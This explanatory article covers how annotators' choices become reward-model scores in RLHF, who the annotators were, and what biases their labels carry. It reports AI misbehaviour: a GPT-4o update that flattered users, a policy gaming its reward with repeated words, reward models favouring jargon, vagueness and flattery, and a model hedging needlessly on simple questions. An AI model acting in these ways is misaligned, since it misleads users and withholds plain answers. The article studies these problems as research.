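# Annotator bias and annotator identity in reward models for text continuations

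## How does a person's choice between two continuations become a reward?

A reward model is a program that gives a single score to a piece of text from a language model. Developers train it on the choices of annotators, people who compare two texts and pick the better one, and then use its scores to train the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the scores come from people's choices, they reflect whatever influenced those choices, including haste, a preference for long answers, political beliefs, and the wording of the instructions. People often call these influences "annotator bias", a term that combines the concern that the annotators judged badly with the separate concern that other people would have judged differently.

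A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. It writes by drawing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. The text it starts from is the prompt, and the text it adds is the continuation. A chatbot's reply is also a continuation, of a prompt that contains a user's question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how much continuations of one prompt can differ. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model with only general pretraining, named George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a gambling statute and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with RLHF and other further training, wrote two sentences about Bush and stopped.

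A developer can write a program to test some properties of a continuation, such as whether a sum is correct or whether a text contains no capital letters. But no such program can settle which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, a choice Lambert gives his audience in *Lecture 8*. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) faced the same difficulty with simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. It was unclear how to write down a reward for a backflip, but a person could watch two clips of a second or two and pick the one that looked more like a backflip. About an hour of such judgements was enough to train the behaviour. The researchers also found that in some domains people could compare two clips more easily than they could score one, and that the comparisons were just as useful for training.

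### The 2019 experiment

At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues brought this method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and first trained it further on books. Given an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book, the model wrote about one more sentence. In one task annotators chose the most "positive and happy" continuation, and in the other they chose the most vividly descriptive one, counting only physical details.

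The annotators worked through Scale AI, a company that sells data labelling. They saw an excerpt with four continuations and picked the best. Showing four let them judge more text for each excerpt they read. Besides written instructions, they had about 50 example comparisons labelled by the researchers. Scale AI also mixed in test items on which several trusted annotators had agreed, and dropped freelancers who did poorly on them, which could in principle exclude people with unusual taste as well as careless ones.

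Five thousand comparisons per task were enough to train a model whose continuations annotators preferred to the starting model's in 88% of cases for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness, by majority vote of three. But these annotators came from the same pool that had supplied the training data, and Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous". A high win rate shows that the model came to suit these annotators, but it can't show that their judgments were right.

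The annotators also didn't agree much with one another. On sentiment, two annotators picked the same continuation out of four 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random picking. Two of the researchers, who had designed the task together, agreed 62% of the time, and a researcher and an annotator agreed 44% of the time. These figures come from the appendix; the main text gives 38% as the agreement between researchers and annotators.

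### From choices to scores

The starting model writes several continuations of a prompt $x$, which differ because each token is sampled at random. An annotator chooses one continuation over another, and a preference pair records the prompt, the chosen continuation $y_w$ and the rejected continuation $y_l$. Training then fits a function $r(x,y)$ that gives chosen continuations higher scores than rejected ones. In practice, this function is a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of next-token probabilities.

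Fitting it takes an assumption about how choices depend on scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of choosing $y_1$ over $y_2$ depend only on the difference of their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give each continuation a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1.1 gives the higher-scoring one a chance of $1/(1+e^{-1.1})$, or about 75%, and a difference of 2.2 gives it about 90%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

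Training then looks for the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable. That amounts to minimising the average, over all preference pairs, of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose one continuation currently scores 1.1 higher than the other. If the annotator chose the higher-scoring one, the pair adds 0.29 to the loss. If the annotator chose the lower-scoring one, it adds 1.39, and training pushes the two scores towards each other. If 75 of 100 annotators choose the first continuation, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(75/25)$, which is also about 1.1. Ziegler and colleagues used the version for four options, in which the chance of picking an option is $e^{r}$ for that option divided by the sum of $e^{r}$ over all four.

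*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score under one prompt leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Only the differences between those scores matter, so a reward of 3 means nothing on its own. The Bradley–Terry loss is old, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as the basis of the most common objective for reward models.

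### From scores to a new policy

The last step trains the language model, now under the name of policy and written $\pi$, to produce continuations with high reward. Left to itself this goes wrong. When Ziegler and colleagues optimised a sentiment score with nothing to hold the policy back, it produced strings like "easily easily easily!", which scored well and meant nothing. So the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\rho$:

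$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho).$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own continuations, of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy gives more probability to text that the starting model would rarely write. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for a given divergence.

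This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \rho(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the starting model with each continuation reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Take two continuations that the starting model finds equally likely, with a reward gap of 1.1. With $\beta = 1$ the solution favours the better one by 3 to 1, which is just the annotators' split. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Ziegler and colleagues chose for summaries of news articles, the odds become about 60,000 to 1. A mild tilt in the annotators' choices can thus turn into near certainty in the text. Actual training does not get all the way there: in a trial with a known reward, the policy was still clearly short of the optimum after two million practice continuations.

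A programming error in the same project showed how closely the policy tracks the annotators' instructions. Annotators were told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, but the error flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The researchers were asleep during the training run, and when they woke, the model was writing only sexually explicit text, even for innocent prompts.

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearrange the solution to express the reward of a continuation as $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term cancels in the difference between two continuations' scores, so developers can substitute the first term for $r$ in the Bradley–Terry loss. This method, called DPO, trains the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model.

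### Where the annotator drops out

The loss does not include the annotator's identity. Each preference record contains only a prompt, the chosen continuation and the rejected one. If two annotators with opposite tastes judge the same pair, the dataset contains two contradictory records, with nothing to indicate that they came from different people.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) state the assumption that makes this acceptable in *How Humans Help LLMs*, which is that there is a single population-wide probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$, and each label is a random draw from it. They note that mainstream reward models rely on this assumption, often without anyone noticing. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) show mathematically that if choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule, the standard fit recovers the preferences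 of a single annotator. When there are many annotators, the fitted preferences may not match those of any real person. A 75% split may mean that everybody leans slightly towards the first continuation, or that three quarters of the annotators are sure of it and the rest are equally sure of the opposite. The fitted reward gap is 1.1 in both cases.

Adding the annotator to the model is easy in theory. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each type of person $i$ their own reward, $r_i(x,y)$, and applies the Bradley–Terry formula within each type. The ordinary loss is the special case in which all the $r_i$ are the same. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling comparisons when the $r_i$ differ produces a score that depends on how the developers sampled the comparisons and which loss they minimised, so the score is not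 a neutral human preference. The survey describes the same problem in DPO, which moves the reward into the policy but doesn't change whose choices it is trained on.

Some versions of the model allow for human error, but only error that favors neither continuation. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Liu and colleagues modeled an annotator as either judging carefully or flipping a coin. If coin flips make up a fifth of the labels, a true 75% preference shows up as 70%, and the fitted reward gap shrinks from 1.1 to about 0.85. The better continuation still gets the higher reward, and if annotators are equally careless everywhere, more data will restore the right order. But more data from the same people won't correct an error that most of them make in the same direction, or give due weight to a view that half the population holds but most of the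 annotators don't.

### Bias needs a standard

Danks and London (2017) complain in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* that people use the word "bias" both as a description and as an accusation. They return to an older, more neutral sense, in which "bias simply refers to deviation from a standard". The standard may be statistical, such as the true average in a population, or moral. The claim that a set of labels is biased is incomplete without a stated standard. In preference data, "bias" can mean at least three different things.

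A *shared bias* is a tendency that most annotators have and that departs from the standard they were asked to apply. Ziegler and colleagues encountered one when they moved from story excerpts to summaries, where the prompt is an article or a Reddit post and the continuation is its summary. The researchers asked for a useful, accurate summary that made sense on its own. After 60,000 comparisons, the policy mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Annotators still preferred its output to human-written summaries in 96% of cases for Reddit posts and 84% for news. The researchers disagreed with them. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), they judge the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message, and they suspect that annotators in a hurry had learned to pick whatever was copied.

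That explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. Copying also had the merit of accuracy. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries from the copying model to be accurate, against 6 of 30 on each from the starting model. The annotators therefore chose rather well by the standard "be accurate", though probably not by the standard "be a good summary in general". Their instructions included both standards but no direction to penalise copying.

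A *group difference* is a systematic difference between the judgements of groups of annotators, and it need not involve a mistake by anyone. Dumoulin and colleagues imagine annotators who must say which of two equally fluent continuations is more fluent. Some lean towards short sentences and others towards long ones, and both groups follow the instruction, which doesn't favour either preference. The dataset as a whole can still be statistically biased, even if every label is an honest and competent answer. For example, it is biased if it is meant to represent the people who will use the model, and those who prefer short sentences are half of the users but a tenth of the annotators.

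An *elicitation artefact* comes from how the question is asked. In an earlier version of their study, Ziegler and colleagues asked for ratings from 1 to 10 instead of choices. As the policy improved, annotators adjusted to the newer samples and their scores drifted, so the same continuation could get a different score late in training than early on, even if the annotator's preferences hadn't changed. Choices avoid this problem but have others. Lambert compares a five-point scale with a tie in the middle to an eight-point scale without one. On the eight-point scale, an annotator who finds the two goldfish poems equally good has to invent a preference.

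The categories overlap in practice. If the summary annotators picked copied sentences because the job rewarded speed, their shared bias was partly an artefact of working conditions, and a slower job might have removed it. It is also harder to define a standard for artefacts than for plain errors. There is no neutral version of the question against which to compare an annotator's answer, because every question has some wording and every scale either allows ties or does not.

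## Who supplies the judgements, and under what instructions?

The most detailed public descriptions of annotators date from 2022 and 2023, when developers were still publishing how they had built their first chat models. Of these developers, OpenAI tested and hired a small team, Anthropic relied mainly on a crowdwork site and tested very little, and OpenAssistant took volunteers.

### Contractors, crowdworkers and volunteers

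*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) introduced InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. The contractors ranked four to nine continuations of a prompt at a time. Every two continuations in a ranking form a preference pair, so one ranking can yield up to 36 pairs. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts, four fifths of them from OpenAI's customers. To save money, the researchers had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each.

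Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey. About three quarters were under 35, nearly 90% had a degree, and men and women were roughly balanced. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, or about four people, and Americans made up 17%. The survey doesn't cover the contractors who didn't reply. OpenAI kept the team small so that researchers could communicate closely with it, and the paper concedes that the team doesn't represent the people who use the models or are affected by them.

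*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes Anthropic's annotator pool. Most of the data came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, where the researchers invited US workers with the site's "master" qualification. Annotators chatted with a model and picked one of two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful reply in conversations where they asked for help, and the more harmful one in conversations where they tried to provoke the model. The two kinds of conversation produced about 160,000 comparisons in total.

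When the researchers first checked, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. They reviewed those people's writing and kept working with the ones whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They conjectured that people who wrote well would also judge well, but never filtered annotators by their judgements. When they checked afterwards, the annotators agreed with the researchers about 63% of the time, which the researchers call poor. They had also tried workers from outside the United States and thought the quality was considerably lower, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study.

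*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of developers' documentation, reports that 68% of these annotators were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and over 70% had a degree. A related Anthropic project, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), compared its 324 crowdworkers with the US census. The proportion who were White was close to the population's (79%, against 75.8%), but the proportion with a degree was much higher (66%, against 32.9%). About 50 of the crowdworkers made about 80% of the attacks on the model, so most of the people counted in the survey had supplied only about a fifth of the data. Any demographic table of this kind can misrepresent the data a reward model learns from, because it counts each person once, regardless of how many labels they supplied.

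*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes data from an open project to build a chatbot. Over 13,500 volunteers took part, writing most of the prompts and replies and ranking the replies. The data cover 35 languages, but English and Spanish dominate. The researchers attribute the Spanish share to publicity from well-known people in Spanish-language machine learning. A few heavy users contributed a significant part of the dataset. About 2% of the volunteers (270 people) answered a survey announced on the project's Discord channel. They were mostly male but varied a good deal in education and knowledge of AI. Volunteers earned points for their work and extra points when other users ranked their replies highly, which gave them a reason to write what other volunteers liked.

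Other annotator pools of the period skewed differently. The pool for Google's *LaMDA* (2022) over-represented people aged 25 to 34. The annotators in DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) all lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as a first language. Several of these pools skewed young and educated, but they differed in nationality, so the annotators of early chat models were not a single group.

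### Screening by agreement

OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors with a test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked continuations, and the researchers compared the results with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI made the final choice subjectively, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers on both flags and rankings.

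Such a test excludes careless people, as intended. But many preference pairs have no correct answer, and a test that includes them also excludes people whose taste differs from the researchers'. Suppose a test has 20 pairs. In 12 of them, one continuation is plainly better and every careful reader picks it. The other eight each offer a short, direct answer and a longer, more thorough one, and the researchers preferred the short answer every time. Of 100 careful candidates, 50 lean towards short answers and pick them in 80% of such pairs, while the other 50 lean towards long answers and pick the short one in only 20%.

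To reach 75%, a candidate has to match the researchers on 15 pairs, including at least three of the eight contested ones. Nearly all of the 50 who lean short will pass, but only about 10 of the 50 who lean long will. A reward model trained on the choices of all 100 candidates would have scored short and long answers equally, because the group was evenly split. The 60 who pass choose the short answer about 70% of the time, so even before they label any training examples, their preferences correspond to a reward gap of about 0.85 in the Bradley–Terry model.

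In the same test, a candidate who flips a coin for every pair has a 2% chance of passing, and a careful candidate who leans long has a 20% chance. Careful candidates fail only because of the eight contested pairs, and all of them would pass a test made up of the 12 clear ones. Ziegler and colleagues' test items were closer to that kind of test, though the trusted annotators behind them may also have shared a taste. Comparing candidates with one another instead of with the researchers doesn't remove the problem. If 60 of the 100 leaned short, the majority answer on contested pairs would usually be the short one, and most of the other 40 would fail.

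It is unclear how much screening annotators for agreement with researchers makes their judgements more uniform. OpenAI also hired contractors from the same vendors without screening them, to check whether outsiders liked the model too. These unscreened annotators agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened ones. If screening had made the pool much more uniform, one would expect the screened group to agree more. But the two groups may have judged different material, and choosing people who agree with researchers doesn't necessarily make them agree more with each other. The screening cutoff was demanding. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so if the tasks are comparable, candidates had to agree with researchers roughly as often as researchers agreed with each other.

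Liu and colleagues describe checks against experts as the industry's standard way to monitor annotators, and argue that these checks work poorly when annotators legitimately differ. They propose measuring self-consistency instead, by comparing each annotator's answers with one another. In the example above, careful candidates of either leaning would give the same answer twice on about 87% of the pairs, while someone flipping a coin would do so on 50%. The check would therefore distinguish careful candidates from careless ones without favouring short answers. However, it would also pass someone who always picked the longer continuation without reading either, so it can't replace a check on whether people are doing the task.

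### What guidelines settle and what they leave open

Written guidelines replace part of the annotator's preference with the developer's. The instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluation define "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", with examples. Under these instructions, a good continuation doesn't assume that "football" means American football, and it rejects the premise if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. An annotator who finds "It's not totally clear" a more tactful answer is still supposed to mark it down.

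The evaluation instructions also include a rule for conflicts, under which truth and harmlessness usually outrank helpfulness. The exception is a continuation that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, as long as the subject isn't a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. When the contractors labelled the training data, however, OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness above both truth and harmlessness. If a prompt asked for something risky, an annotator who followed instructions could therefore choose a continuation that complied well during training and one that declined during evaluation, without any change of mind. The researchers acknowledge that they were training the model partly on their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

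Instructions can also have unintended effects. OpenAI's researchers told annotators to reward "epistemic humility", meaning an honest admission of uncertainty. The trained model sometimes hedged on simple questions with clear answers. The researchers suspected, but didn't test, that the reward model had learned to favour hedging in itself. If they are right, the hedging is an elicitation artefact caused by the wording of the instructions rather than by annotator error.

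Annotators still have to decide a great deal themselves. One of OpenAI's sample tasks is to write a story about a wise frog. The guidelines call for clear language and no rambling, which doesn't help much in choosing between two clear stories of reasonable length. On politics, the guidelines rule out false claims and language that denigrates a group, but two paragraphs on rent control can meet both conditions while one begins with tenants and the other with housing supply. For borderline cases, annotators were told to consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant, and otherwise to use their "best judgment".

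Annotators' taste probably affects their judgements more often than their politics does. Requests to write something were by far the largest category of prompts. Only 7.7% of the reward model's training prompts asked for opinionated content, and 1.1% for a moral judgement.

Anthropic deliberately left more to its annotators. Bai and colleagues let them apply their own ideas of "helpful" and "harmful", hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller set with closer checks. They told annotators that "lying isn't helpful", but annotators often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, and the researchers hadn't expected them to check facts much. Annotators can reward honesty only as far as they have the time and knowledge to recognise dishonesty. The same limit applies to specialist subjects. OpenAI generally told contractors to skip prompts they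 lacked the expertise to judge, which leaves the hardest prompts with fewer labels. Data companies now recruit programmers, doctors and other specialists for such work, but developers publish little about who these people are.

### Votes, clicks and AI labellers

Some judgements come from people who never agreed to be annotators. Anthropic first trained its reward models on comparisons drawn from sites such as Reddit and StackExchange, where readers vote on posts and answers, and then on crowdworkers' choices. For Llama 2, Meta used StackExchange data, about 1.4 million comparisons of its own and, as Chalkidis notes, Anthropic's published dataset. The choices of a few dozen Anthropic crowdworkers therefore helped train Meta's reward models, although Meta's own comparisons far outnumbered them. On public comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt and vote between replies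 from two unnamed models. ChatGPT sometimes shows its users two replies and asks which they prefer. Lodoen and Orchard reproduce such a screen in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and presume that the answers help train a later reward model.

Users have an advantage over contractors because they know what they wanted. OpenAI's contractors had to guess the intention behind a stranger's prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that some of those guesses may have been wrong. But users follow no guidelines and are not screened, and those who give feedback may differ from those who don't.

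On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more eager to flatter and agree with users. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company said that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies, and it believed that its changes, taken together, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In a small trial before the release, users had seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

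This is evidence that user clicks can shift what a model is rewarded for, but the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI thought the changes may have caused the trouble in combination, though each had looked beneficial on its own. Its account gives no estimate of how much the clicks alone contributed.

The other alternative to paid annotators is a language model. In the simplest arrangement, a developer gives a model a written principle and two continuations, asks which fits the principle better, and records the answer as if an annotator had given it. Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, uses a list of principles that draws partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic presents the list as a way to make a model's values explicit rather than implicit in human feedback. OpenAI used a model more narrowly for GPT-4, to generate comparisons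 about invented facts that it added to its reward model's data.

An AI labeller can follow long guidelines without getting tired, but its labels still depend on human judgement. People choose the principles, and the labelling model has usually been trained with RLHF itself, so it may pass on the preferences of its own annotators. It is hard to tell how far AI labellers have replaced people. Chalkidis quotes Meta's statement, about Llama 3, that "most of our training data is model-generated". But the continuations in a preference pair normally come from a model even when a person chooses between them, so the statement doesn't establish who did the judging. He also notes that the most recent documents from Anthropic and OpenAI don't explain how the companies use human-collected data, if they still use any.

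### What developers and datasets disclose

Chalkidis checked the public documentation of six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) against ten questions and graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (a complete account). Only early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama had high-quality answers. He found nothing on how the developers hired and prepared annotators for Gemma, Qwen, GPT-4 or later GPT models. For Claude 3 and 4, Anthropic mentions several data-work platforms that manage the workers. Google refers to diversity of gender, age and ethnicity in "certain" Gemini projects, but it is unclear whether these include preference data.

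Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the decline, including commercial secrecy, a shift of attention to new capabilities, and the growing use of AI feedback. His survey, which he conducted alone and last updated in September 2025, covers only public documents, and companies may well keep better records than they publish. The few figures in circulation can also be misread. In OpenAI's table, 53% is the share of InstructGPT's contractors who described their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, but Chalkidis gives it as the share based in Southeast Asia.

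The datasets themselves contain even less. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) say that researchers can usually see the prompt, the continuations and the choice, often a timestamp, and sometimes an identifier for the annotator. Researchers can rarely find out what an annotator had read earlier in the day, how long the shift had lasted, or whether there were breaks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk want these records because they suspect that strain from the work shifts annotators' choices. They have no new data to show that it does, but nobody can check without such records. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) is an exception to the general pattern because it includes a profile of each participant.

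Some developers also discard certain answers after collecting them. Anthropic asked its annotators how strongly they preferred the chosen reply, then discarded every comparison with the weakest rating and treated the rest the same. OpenAI encouraged its contractors to mark ties when two continuations seemed about equally good, and dropped the ties before training the reward model.

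## Which errors do annotators share, and are their choices stable?

A bias that most annotators share doesn't average out as random errors do. It is also hard to isolate in ordinary preference data because features of a text are often correlated. Longer answers, for example, tend to contain more information, lists and technical terms, so annotators who usually pick the longer answer may be rewarding its length or any of these other features.

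Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features separately: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily). They had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite the answer to exaggerate one feature, and then rewrite that version to remove the feature. In the jargon version of an answer about exercise, for example, healthy blood pressure became "hemodynamic homeostasis". They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original answer, so any habit GPT-4o has when it rewrites text should appear in both.

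The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair. For four features, the annotators were British and American participants from Prolific, a site that recruits people for research. The vagueness questions required knowledge of language-processing research, so three of the researchers judged those pairs. The researchers also gave the pairs to four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference datasets, and to three chat models acting as judges.

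Across the five features, the models chose the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases and went against the human majority in about 40%. But the features differed a great deal:

- Reward models picked the version with lists 89.5% of the time, and people picked it about as often.
- Reward models picked the longer version 60.1% of the time, and people 33.7%.
- Reward models picked the jargon version 47.5% of the time, and people 20.9%. The models didn't favour jargon overall, but they tolerated it far more than people did.
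- On vagueness, reward models picked the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.
- Reward models picked the flattering version slightly less often than people did. The chat models picked it 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Lists are therefore the clearest case of a preference that people and reward models share. Whether this preference is an error depends on the standard. Bharadwaj and colleagues call it a potential bias because some arguments read better as prose. But they also measure a model's mistakes against the majority human choice, and by that measure the models' preference for lists is nearly right.

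The human majority is an unreliable benchmark for some of the other features. The researchers scored agreement among the three judges as 100% for a unanimous vote and 67% for a two-to-one vote. Three people flipping coins would be unanimous a quarter of the time and average 75%. The judges averaged 72% on length and 74% on sycophancy. The sycophancy votes were also split about evenly overall, so no model could have matched them reliably, and the 41% disagreement there is little evidence about the reward models. The results for jargon and vagueness are more reliable, although the judges for vagueness were researchers who already regarded it as a flaw.

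### From a mild lean to a strong one

To find the source of the models' biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 preference pairs from the Skywork data. When only one of two continuations used lists, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12 on average) and a moderate positive correlation with those of a strong reward model (+0.36).

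A reward model can exaggerate annotators' bias even if it fits its training data perfectly. If the 54.4% reflects only a liking for jargon, the Bradley–Terry fit gives jargon a bonus of about 0.18. Annotators choosing between two otherwise equal answers would still pick the plain one 46% of the time, but the reward model would score the jargon version higher in every pair.

Training a policy on that score can widen the difference. With $\beta = 0.1$ and two answers that are equally likely under the starting model, a bonus of 0.18 makes the jargon version nearly six times as likely as the plain one. The 65.5% figure for lists gives a bonus of 0.64, which makes the list version about 600 times as likely as the one without a list.

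This arithmetic can't explain the results for length, where people and the reward models leaned in opposite directions. Length was related to annotators' choices in much the same way in the Skywork sample as in the test, so those 2,500 pairs don't explain the models' lean either. The models' lean could come from the rest of the data, from features that accompany length, or from the pretrained models the developers started with.

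Annotators mildly favoured jargon in the training data, but people clearly rejected it in the test. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when nothing else differs. The test also used different people from those who labelled the training data. The study therefore shows that reward models can favour features that a group of readers dislikes, but it doesn't show how much of this the original annotators caused.

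### Training against the features

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried a remedy they call counterfactual data augmentation. They looked for training pairs in which neither continuation had a given feature, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. They put the new pair into the training data with the same continuation marked as chosen. Because only the rejected continuation had the feature, the reward model learned to score that feature lower. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each feature.

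On average, the models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The table gives the changes for each feature in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose the exaggerated version | Change in disagreement with people |
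| --- | --- | --- |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

The models' agreement with people clearly improved only on vagueness and jargon. They had already agreed with people about lists, and the extra training seems to have reduced that agreement. When the researchers combined the new pairs for length, jargon and vagueness, the models went from choosing jargon 47.5% of the time to about 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. But they still chose longer answers 45.2% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. The remedy also requires someone to decide in advance that a feature is a fault, which may depend on the reader, since a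 doctor asking about blood pressure may want the technical term.

### Did the annotator have a preference?

Near-chance agreement on some pairs may also mean that the judges had no real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is common in preference data. They draw on six decades of survey research, starting with Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. People often answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

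Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response and illustrate them with ratings from PRISM, a dataset in which participants scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale.

A *non-attitude* is an answer from somebody who has no opinion. In one exchange, a user said "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. One participant saw this exchange three times and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100.

A *constructed preference* is an opinion that a person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. One participant gave a score of 87 on one occasion and 54 on another to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind.

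A *measurement artefact* results from a failure in the rating process. For example, one person gave the same reply 47 and then 1. The reply only repeated the user's prompt, and the person probably didn't read it properly the first time.

A *genuine preference* stays much the same over time and across different wordings of the question. It can still waver on a difficult subject.

Annotators can be consistent without rating what the developer wanted them to rate. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may give stable ratings of different qualities. Repeating the question won't reveal the misunderstanding, but asking the annotators what they meant might.

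### How common inconsistency is

To estimate how often ratings are unstable, Ghafouri and colleagues found pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent. The paper's appendix gives a much higher figure for PRISM, about 55% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, without explaining the difference.

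Even the lower percentages include reasonable differences of opinion. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had the same reply text. The other 71 compared different replies, which may deserve different scores. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that the prompts in four of them differed in harmfulness. More than half of the 240 discrepancies came from those four pairs, and in most of the larger discrepancies the rater gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers considered worse.

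The three PluriHarms prompt pairs considered equivalent offer better evidence. People's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. In one pair, both prompts asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits. The version about "ignoring alarms" averaged 79.6 for harm, and the version about suppressing automatic shutdown averaged 64.7. One person rated them 100 and 0. Only 5% of people rated two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives more than 30 points apart. People who know little about reactors may have had only the wording to judge by.

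The researchers sorted inconsistent ratings into four types, using only the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The sample is small and contains only inconsistent ratings, so it can't show what share of all ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a stable opinion about the content. This criterion almost guaranteed that small talk would be classed as non-attitudes, as all 18 cases of it were.

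Inattention is a simpler explanation for many of these cases. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent, and that inconsistency varied with wording and content. But a person can pass an attention check and still click quickly through a greeting, and their rating would look the same whether they had no opinion or weren't concentrating.

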